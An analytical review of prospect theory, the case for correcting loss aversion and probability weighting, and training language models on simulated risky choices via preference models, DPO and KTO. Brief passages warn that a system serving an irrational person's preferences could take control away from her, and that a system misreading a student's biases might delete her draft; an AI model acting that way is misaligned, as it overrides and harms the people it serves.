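The argument for treating loss aversion and probability weighting as errors matters most when one person has to decide for another. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a correction for such cases, as when a doctor must choose for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about risky treatments. Bleichrodt and colleagues would prefer to go through the patient's inconsistent answers with her. When that is impossible, they use prospect theory to describe how she answered and expected utility to decide what to do.

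Suppose the patient said that she would risk an operation that either cures or kills only if the chance of a cure was at least 90%. If death counts as 0 and full health as 1, expected utility implies that her present condition is worth 0.90 to her. But suppose she thought of a cure as a gain from her present condition and of death as a loss. Prospect theory then gives

w(0.9) × (1 − u) = λ × w(0.1) × u,

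where u is the value of her present condition. With the 1992 parameters, the weights are 0.71 and 0.17 and λ is 2.25, so u is 0.65.

Suppose the only operation available has an 80% chance of success. The doctor should not operate if he uses the uncorrected value, but he should if he uses the corrected one, even though the patient said she would refuse any operation with less than a 90% chance. Armstrong and Mindermann see the same danger on a larger scale, because a system that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

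The size of the correction is also uncertain. Bleichrodt and colleagues used typical values from earlier research, such as a γ of 0.61. With a λ of 1.07, the lowest of the three meta-analytic estimates, u would be 0.796 and the operation would be practically a toss-up, so the doctor's decision would depend on a disputed estimate of the average person's loss aversion.

In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared two standard ways of measuring utility. The two should agree but normally don't, and the experiment found that the correction removed the difference. This is good evidence that prospect theory describes how people answer such questions, but it doesn't establish that loss aversion should have no influence on the decision. A doctor could accept the value of 0.65 and still give extra weight to the possibility of leaving the patient worse off than she is now.

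There is a separate argument that refusing small bets is a mistake. A person who refuses the $6/$4 flip 100 times gives up $100 on average, and accepting every flip would have carried less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. Few people who knew this would turn down all 100 flips if offered them together, so refusing them one at a time looks like a failure to consider them together. The argument is weaker for someone who will be offered the flip only once.

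### Risk attitudes that may be rational

The correction assumes that good decisions maximise expected utility, which some philosophers dispute. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. She thinks maximising expected utility is rational but not required.

In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, each person has a risk function r that rises from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is

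u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. A person is guaranteed at least the worst outcome, and r determines how much the chance of improving on it counts. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² values the $6/$4 flip at −4 + 0.25 × 10 = −1.5, so she refuses it. She hasn't miscalculated, and she doesn't mind losing a dollar more than she enjoys winning one. This is a fourth explanation of the refusal, and a system that "corrected" her would replace one reasonable attitude with another. She values the package of 100 flips at about $72, so she can consistently refuse one flip and accept a hundred.

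The theory can accommodate much of prospect theory. If r has the shape of the 1992 weighting curve for gains, someone who values every dollar equally will show the certainty effect and all four attitudes in the fourfold pattern. On Buchak's view, these choices could be a reasonable way to pursue one's ends.

Framing effects are harder to defend in this way, because the risk function r applies to outcomes, not to gains and losses from a reference point. In Kahneman and Tversky's money problem, both groups faced the same final amounts, so no risk function explains why most people took the sure option under one description and gambled under the other. The theory also doesn't support a special dislike of losses that depends on what a person counts as a loss.

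### There may be no underlying preference

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, dispute the idea that when a person's choices conflict, one expresses her real preference and the other is an error. In one experiment they discuss, by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, while others received the mug and could sell it. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Nobody thinks that ownership is a good reason for doubling the value of a mug, but that doesn't show that either valuation is wrong.

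Infante and colleagues call the usual view the model of the inner rational agent. It treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell, and biases as faults in the shell. The method of Bleichrodt and colleagues fits this model because it assumes that a patient's conflicting answers are imperfect readings of preferences that obey expected utility. Infante and colleagues object that psychologists have found no such chooser and that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

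Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect knowledge, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how cake tastes and what fruit does for his health, but these facts may not determine which is better. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination and taking whatever is in front. Removing every mistake from Joe's thinking might therefore leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

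The argument holds only if there is no verdict for SuperReasoner to find, and Infante and colleagues accept that sometimes there is one. If energy suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has made a mistake. *The econ within or the econ above*, a later reply, defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes be consistent. But a person could make her two valuations of the mug consistent by changing either one, so consistency alone doesn't determine which to trust.

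Some of the human patterns are therefore more clearly mistakes than others. Choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect is a mistake on any of these views. Framing effects are at least inconsistent, though it may be unclear which answer to correct. Probability weighting is an error under expected utility but can be reasonable under Buchak's theory. Loss aversion is the hardest to classify, because losing $4 may upset a person more than winning $4 would please her, and that feeling is part of the outcome for her.

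### Assuming a known bias

The most direct way to infer people's values from their choices is to specify in advance what errors they make. Systematic errors can even help an observer who knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a rational person who stays away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is optimistic can tell which one that is.

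A wrong assumption about a person's biases can be worse than no assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who assumes she overvalues immediate pleasure may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and a system built on that conclusion might delete her draft so she could write it again.

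For the coin flip, this approach requires someone to decide how much of λ is error. Current datasets can help estimate λ, but they can't show what share of it to remove. In choices13k, a refusal from someone who hates losing looks the same as one from someone who misjudged the bet.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. An observer who knows what a person wants in some tasks can learn how her choices depart from those goals, then use that to infer her goals in other tasks.

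Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others had a built-in bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how each agent planned, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. They scored the inferred rewards by having a perfect planner pursue them and calculating how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

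Learning the agents' planning bias helped. Averaged over 12 kinds of agent, the network earned 89.5% of the available reward with a learned model of planning, 67.0% with planning assumed to be perfect, and 79.7% with planning assumed to be good but subject to random errors. However, the network only approximates real planning. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network.

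Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of precision outweighs the benefit of learning. Their figures are somewhat more favourable to learning than this conclusion. When the agents also made random errors, the exact planner sometimes earned less than 10%, and it averaged 71.9% over all the agents.

The results also show how far prediction and values can come apart. The table gives figures for the agents that planned perfectly.

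| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Available reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Planning learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Planning and rewards learned together, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted best recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The exact planner's accuracy is probably low partly because several moves are often equally good. The 2.6% figure is also suspicious, because the published table repeats it for every kind of agent. But a second version without a starting assumption averaged −3.9%, while the corresponding versions that started from near-perfect planning earned about 85%.

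The method assumes that the observer knows the goal in some tasks and that people make mistakes in the same way in the others. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem. They also did not test the method on human participants, and if they had, they could not have looked up the participants' true values to check its answers.

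Current simulators have only some of the data needed to infer what people value. Many experiments in Psych-101 award points, and it's reasonable to assume that participants wanted them, though some may have wanted to finish quickly. The problems in choices13k where one gamble dominates the other also have a clear right answer. These problems reveal carelessness, but they can't show whether a person overweights losses by mistake, because the dominated gamble is worse no matter how much the person minds losing.

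A more useful experiment would have people bet for someone else and explicitly tell them to earn as much as possible on average. If they still refused the $6/$4 flip, they would be making a mistake by the standard they had agreed to. Researchers would then have to show that the same mistake explains what people do with their own money, since they may have other reasons to refuse in that case.

### Considered judgements as the target

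Researchers could let people separate their own values from their mistakes, rather than doing it for them. The simulator would then predict what a person would choose after thinking the problem through, and developers would use that predicted choice in place of the person's first answer.

Infante and colleagues discuss a case in which two of the statistician Leonard Savage's own preferences together violated expected utility, which he had defended as a standard of rational choice. He first preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He then preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

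To find out whether he stood by his preferences, Savage rewrote all four options as prizes on 100 numbered lottery tickets. In each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On tickets 1 to 11, both choices are between $500,000 on every ticket and $2.5 million on ten tickets with nothing on the other. Savage decided that tickets 12 to 100 were irrelevant and changed his second preference to match the first, although he still felt drawn to his original answer.

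Not everyone who thinks hard about the problem reaches Savage's conclusion. Under Buchak's theory, a rational person can keep both of the original preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974) in which people disagreed about which answers to a problem of this kind were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. If a person's conclusion depends on which argument she happens to read, "what she would choose on reflection" isn't yet a definite target.

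This approach therefore needs an assumption about which kind of reflection counts. Someone has to decide how much information people receive, which arguments they read and how long they have to think. These decisions are normative too, but they are easier to discuss openly than a correction hidden inside a fitted parameter.

Records of people reflecting on their choices barely exist. Participants in choices13k usually saw the results of their choices, but learning what a gamble paid is different from considering whether it was reasonable to choose it. Developers could ask a language model to simulate a person's reflection, since its training data includes many arguments about risk. But they would have nothing to check the answer against, and the model might just follow the prompt, as GPT-4o may have done when Yechiam and Tarabeih showed it abstracts about loss aversion.

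Researchers could collect the data by showing people their own conflicting choices, giving them the best arguments for each side in random order, and asking again some weeks later. If people settled on the same answers whichever argument they read first, a simulator would have stable answers to learn. If their answers still depended on the order of the arguments, Infante and colleagues would probably be right about those choices, and even a perfect simulator would reveal no underlying preference.

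## Training another system on simulated choices

Developers can train a system on simulated choices without establishing whether those choices reflect what people value. The training treats every choice as a preference, so the trained system can reproduce both people's mistakes and the simulator's errors.

### From simulated choices to a trained system

The usual way to train a language model on preferences has three steps, and a simulator replaces people in the first:

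1. The simulator compares many pairs of options and picks one from each pair.
2. Developers fit a preference model to these picks. It gives every option a score, r.
3. They train another system to produce options with high scores.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

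When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit the scores by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the picks.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the third step, in which developers maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the system might reach high scores with ungrammatical text. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, the trained system produces each option with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the option's score.

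Suppose the simulator follows prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters and η = 1, so it accepts the $6/$4 coin flip 19% of the time. The preference model then scores accepting about 1.4 below refusing. Prospect theory gives the flip the same negative value, so the preference model fully reproduces the simulator's loss aversion.

If the starting system accepts the flip half the time and β is 1, the trained system accepts it 19% of the time, the same rate as the simulated people. If β is 0.1, it accepts less than once in a million. With a weak penalty, the system therefore almost always makes the majority's choice. The 19% might be a minority who always want the flip, and this system would almost always refuse it for them too.

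A strong penalty has the opposite problem. A system that accepts 99% of the time before training with β at 1 still accepts 96% of the time afterward, although the simulated people mostly refuse.

### A hundred refused flips

A simulator that always takes the option with the higher prospect-theory value rejects a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $4, and a system trained on its choices will learn to do the same. Refusing 100 of these flips gives up $100 on average to avoid about a 1.8% chance of losing money overall.

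Under prospect theory, whether the simulated person would endorse that policy depends on whether she judges the flips separately or together. If she judges them separately, each has a value of −1.4 and she refuses all 100. If she judges only the total, then with the same parameters the package is worth about as much to her as a certain $80. A system trained on single flips learns only that she refuses them, and training it on more single flips would never reveal that she would accept the package.

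Many people who saw the totals would probably tell the system to accept, but someone who has to watch about 50 separate losses might reasonably decide otherwise.

The 1.8% figure applies only when one person gets all 100 flips. If a system accepts one flip for each of 100 people, about half of them lose $4, and the winners don't pay them back. The system's total is the same in both cases, so a developer who looks only at totals could easily miss the difference.

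### Finding the source of an error

A system trained this way can go wrong for several reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Human bias, copied faithfully | The system refuses every $6/$4 flip because most people do | Give new participants the same problems and see whether they show the bias as strongly. Then show them the policy's results over many choices and ask whether they want it |
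| Artifact of the model or prompt | The system prefers whichever option comes first | Change the order, labels, language or underlying model, and give people the same versions |
| Wrong population | The system expects students to choose plainly worse gambles as often as online workers do | Collect choices from the people the system will serve |
| Extrapolation | The system treats a bet of $40,000 like a bet of $4 | Hold out whole types of problem, such as those with large stakes, instead of random problems |

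The first test has two parts because a bias may be a mistake even if the model copies it accurately. The second test needs human participants because people also respond to wording. If a model's answer changes with the wording, that change is an artifact only if people's answers don't change in the same way.

If a simulator rates everything too favourably by the same amount, the trained system is unaffected, because the differences between scores stay the same. Random guessing does more harm because it shrinks these differences. Suppose 27.6% of participants guess, as Thomas and colleagues estimated for choices13k, and 90% of the others prefer A. Only 79% of the choices used to train the preference model are then for A, and the difference in scores falls from 2.2 to 1.3. The trained system still leans towards A, but its behaviour before training has more influence.

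Extrapolation can be the most harmful problem because a formula may fit every small bet and fail on large ones. With the 1992 parameters and an η of 1, the formula predicts that 57% of people will accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $4. If both amounts are 10,000 times larger, it predicts that practically everyone will risk $40,000 to win $120,000. A preference model that used this formula would give the large bet an enormous score, and training would push the system towards bets like it. Tests on choices13k would not reveal the problem, because the amounts in that dataset are small.

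### Populations and personas

In the best comparison across populations, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lottery choices from surveys in four cities. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and had the models answer as that person. They then estimated a risk-aversion coefficient, here called R, from the utility function

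u(x) = x^(1−R) / (1 − R).

An R of zero means risk neutrality, and higher values mean more risk aversion.

| City | Participants | R for people | R for GPT-4o | R for o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In one of the Sydney lotteries, the gamble was an even chance of 20 or 0.5, with an expected value of 10.25. This gamble is worth a sure 7.3 with the R estimated for people, but only 1.7 with GPT-4o's. A system trained on GPT-4o's choices would therefore take a sure 2 over the gamble on behalf of people who would want about 7.3 to give it up.

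Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more risk averse than people, except in Hong Kong, where o1-mini was less risk averse than the participants. The models were generally more cautious even though the prompts told them to focus on differences in expected value, which should have reduced their risk aversion.

Song and colleagues also ran the Hong Kong and Nanjing simulations in Chinese, which was closer to most of those participants' everyday language. All four estimates moved further from the human ones. GPT-4o's R for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, while the other three changed by at most 0.12. The simulated people were the same in both languages, so the change is an artifact of the prompt. Song and colleagues suggest it occurred because the models learned mostly from English text.

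The Dhaka participants were all male taxi drivers without degrees. Song and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety limited o1-mini's accuracy. That is an odd explanation, because the model wasn't trained on the survey. Its training data may have included little about how taxi drivers in Dhaka choose.

The differences between people and models may be less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Those tests compare values of R that a regression predicted from each person's age, gender, education and income, and they seem to ignore the uncertainty in the regression. The lotteries also contain no losses, so they can't show whether the models exaggerate loss aversion.

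A persona can introduce a larger error than a language does. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The model could play up to 50 rounds and stop at any time.

| Persona | Starting balance | Average rounds played | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle-income | $500 | 7.8 | $22.48 |
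| Poor | $50 | 37.4 | $6.74 |

Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 reproduced prospect theory without being told to. The reasoning is that a poor person is in the domain of losses and therefore seeks risk. However, the prompts also told the rich persona to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks". These goals could explain the whole difference between the personas' choices. Also, a person with $50 is in the domain of losses only if she compares it with a larger amount. Swapping the two goals would separate the effect of wealth from that of the instruction.

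GPT-4.1 also learned little from playing. One machine had a 50% chance of paying back double the bet. Another had a 35% chance, so players lost an average of 30 cents per dollar bet. The model rated the fairness of the two machines at 60 and 54 out of 100. The poor persona played longest on every machine. A system trained on these records could learn that poor people want to keep betting on a machine that takes their money. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether they do.

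### Training on risky choices

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested whether a language model can learn a risk attitude from another chooser. They used a utility function to simulate the chooser's decisions between random gambles, then trained six small open models on those decisions. One of the functions they tried was prospect theory's value function, with the usual exponent of 0.88 and loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. Its reference point was 500, so a payoff of 300 counted as a loss of 200.

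They compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate preference model and trains the system directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models matched 85% to 93% of the prospect-theory chooser's new choices after DPO, compared with 77% to 87% after supervised fine-tuning. The formula itself would match only 95%, because it generated the choices with some randomness. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt, without any training, didn't help.

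The models were then given four options instead of two. Those trained with DPO on prospect theory matched 71% to 79% of choices, compared with 84% for the formula. Most of the drop therefore comes from the formula's choices being harder to predict. But the best model also fell further behind the formula, by five percentage points instead of two, which is a small extrapolation error.

On a questionnaire about everyday risks, a model trained on gambles to seek risk became much more willing to take financial risks, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed less. A system trained on simulated bets may therefore not apply the same attitude to a medical decision, which would limit both the harm from a wrong attitude and the benefit from a right one.

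Wang and colleagues knew the right answer to every problem because they had chosen the formula. With real people, a developer has to find out what the formula should be. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, let language models supply the answer. They trained versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 with 8 and 7 billion weights, in three steps:

1. A language model wrote 400 descriptions of people, and each model that was to be trained classified them as risk seeking, neutral or averse.
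2. For each person, the researchers paired a statement that fitted this label with one that didn't. A risk seeker might find it thrilling to place risky bets, for instance.
3. They used DPO to make the fitting statement more likely.

The labels contain a strong stereotype. Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. Research on people also finds that women are more risk averse on average, but the difference is usually smaller. Nobody asked real people what they would choose here, and if a label is wrong, training on it makes the model repeat its own mistake more consistently.

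The researchers then had the models choose gambles as new personas and fitted prospect theory to the choices. The table shows λ before and after training.

| Persona's attitude to risk | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks it with gains and losses | 0.42 → 0.16 | 1.03 → 0.98 |
| Seeks it with gains, avoids it with losses | 0.53 → 0.74 | 1.05 → 1.07 |
| Avoids it with gains, seeks it with losses | 0.31 → 0.13 | 1.03 → 1.01 |
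| Avoids it with gains and losses | 0.32 → 0.55 | 1.03 → 1.09 |

Every value moved in the intended direction, but Llama's most cautious personas still have a λ below 1, which means their choices give losses less weight than equal gains. The exponent for gains hardly changed. In the later conference version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) accordingly claim an improvement only in the parameters for losses.

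The size of λ is hard to interpret. The published formula compares the sure amount a model accepts, which is in dollars, with the gamble's subjective value, which is not in dollars. If the researchers fitted the formula as published, λ partly converts one scale into the other. The table is therefore decent evidence that training changed the choices, but poor evidence of how loss averse the models became.

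### Prospect theory as part of the training method

In these experiments a bias enters through the training data. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, builds part of prospect theory into the training method on purpose. It needs only a label for each answer, good or bad, instead of a comparison between two answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the value of an answer as

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer, and v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one.

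Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The reward r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall. Training therefore raises the value of a good answer only if r increases by more than z₀, and each further increase adds less value than the last.

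The method keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity but changes most of the rest. It replaces the power function from 1992 because that function makes training unstable. It leaves out probability weighting because people who read a model's answer don't see the probabilities of all the answers it might have given. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so the method has no loss aversion either.

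When Ethayarajh and colleagues varied these weights, they generally got the best results by giving good answers the same total weight as bad ones or up to one and a half times as much. Loss-averse people do the opposite and give losses more weight than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as avoiding toxic text. They choose the settings to make the model better instead of copying them from people.

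KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. In one test on school mathematics, it scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. Replacing KTO's curve with a straight line reduced its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%. This shows that the curve helps training, but not that it describes how people judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues think a function based on bets with money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

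They also show that DPO has an implicit form of loss aversion. Its loss function is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. If the preferred answer's lead rises from 0 to 1, the loss falls by 0.38, but if the lead drops from 0 to −1, the loss rises by 0.62. The drop therefore changes the loss about 1.6 times as much as the equal rise.

This asymmetry concerns how the system learns, not how it treats money. A system trained with KTO or DPO would accept every $6/$4 flip if the training data consistently marked accepting as the better answer. Developers can also see and change λ_D and λ_U, whereas they have no such setting for loss aversion in simulated choices.

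### Simulated feedback and real users

Few experiments have trained a system on simulated people and then tested it on real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative one, reported in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with simulated users, varying only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on what real users had written to chatbots.

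In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator. Training with the role-playing simulator had raised the assistant's scores with that simulator, so the improvement was specific to it.

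On a benchmark of real users' requests, using a larger model as the simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it was role-playing. Adding personas and real opening messages made role-play more useful, though still less so than the fine-tuned simulator. Assistants trained with role-play also did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, while those trained with the fine-tuned simulator had no such drop when tested with role-play. Testing a trained system with a second simulator is therefore an easy way to find artifacts before testing it with people.

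The simulators in this experiment only wrote the users' messages. Other language models scored the conversations, with the same judges for every assistant. The experiment therefore shows the value of realistic behaviour in training, but it doesn't test simulated preferences.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the ratings that 31 simulators and 451 people gave the same AI agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than people, and they often gave higher ratings. If simulators inflated every rating equally, the error would cancel out in a Bradley–Terry model, but if they were especially generous towards one kind of failure, training on their ratings would make that failure more common.

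*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) comes closest to the three-step procedure. Its simulator is a large preference model, trained on real feedback, that scores two answers and picks one at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry model. This is convenient for comparing training methods, but the simulated choices fit the Bradley–Terry model by construction, while real choices may not, because one person's preferences can conflict and different people can disagree.

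None of these three experiments concerns risk. A limited search found no experiment that compares a system trained on simulated choices between gambles with one trained on real choices, though such an experiment may exist.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could record a group's choices between gambles, then train one copy of a system on those choices, a second on a simulator's choices for the same problems, and a third to maximize expected value. Each copy would then bet small sums for new people from the same group, who would see the results and decide which copy to keep. If the first two copies behaved differently, the cause would be inaccuracy in the simulator's choices. If people preferred the third copy to the first, they would be rejecting a policy learned from their own group's choices.
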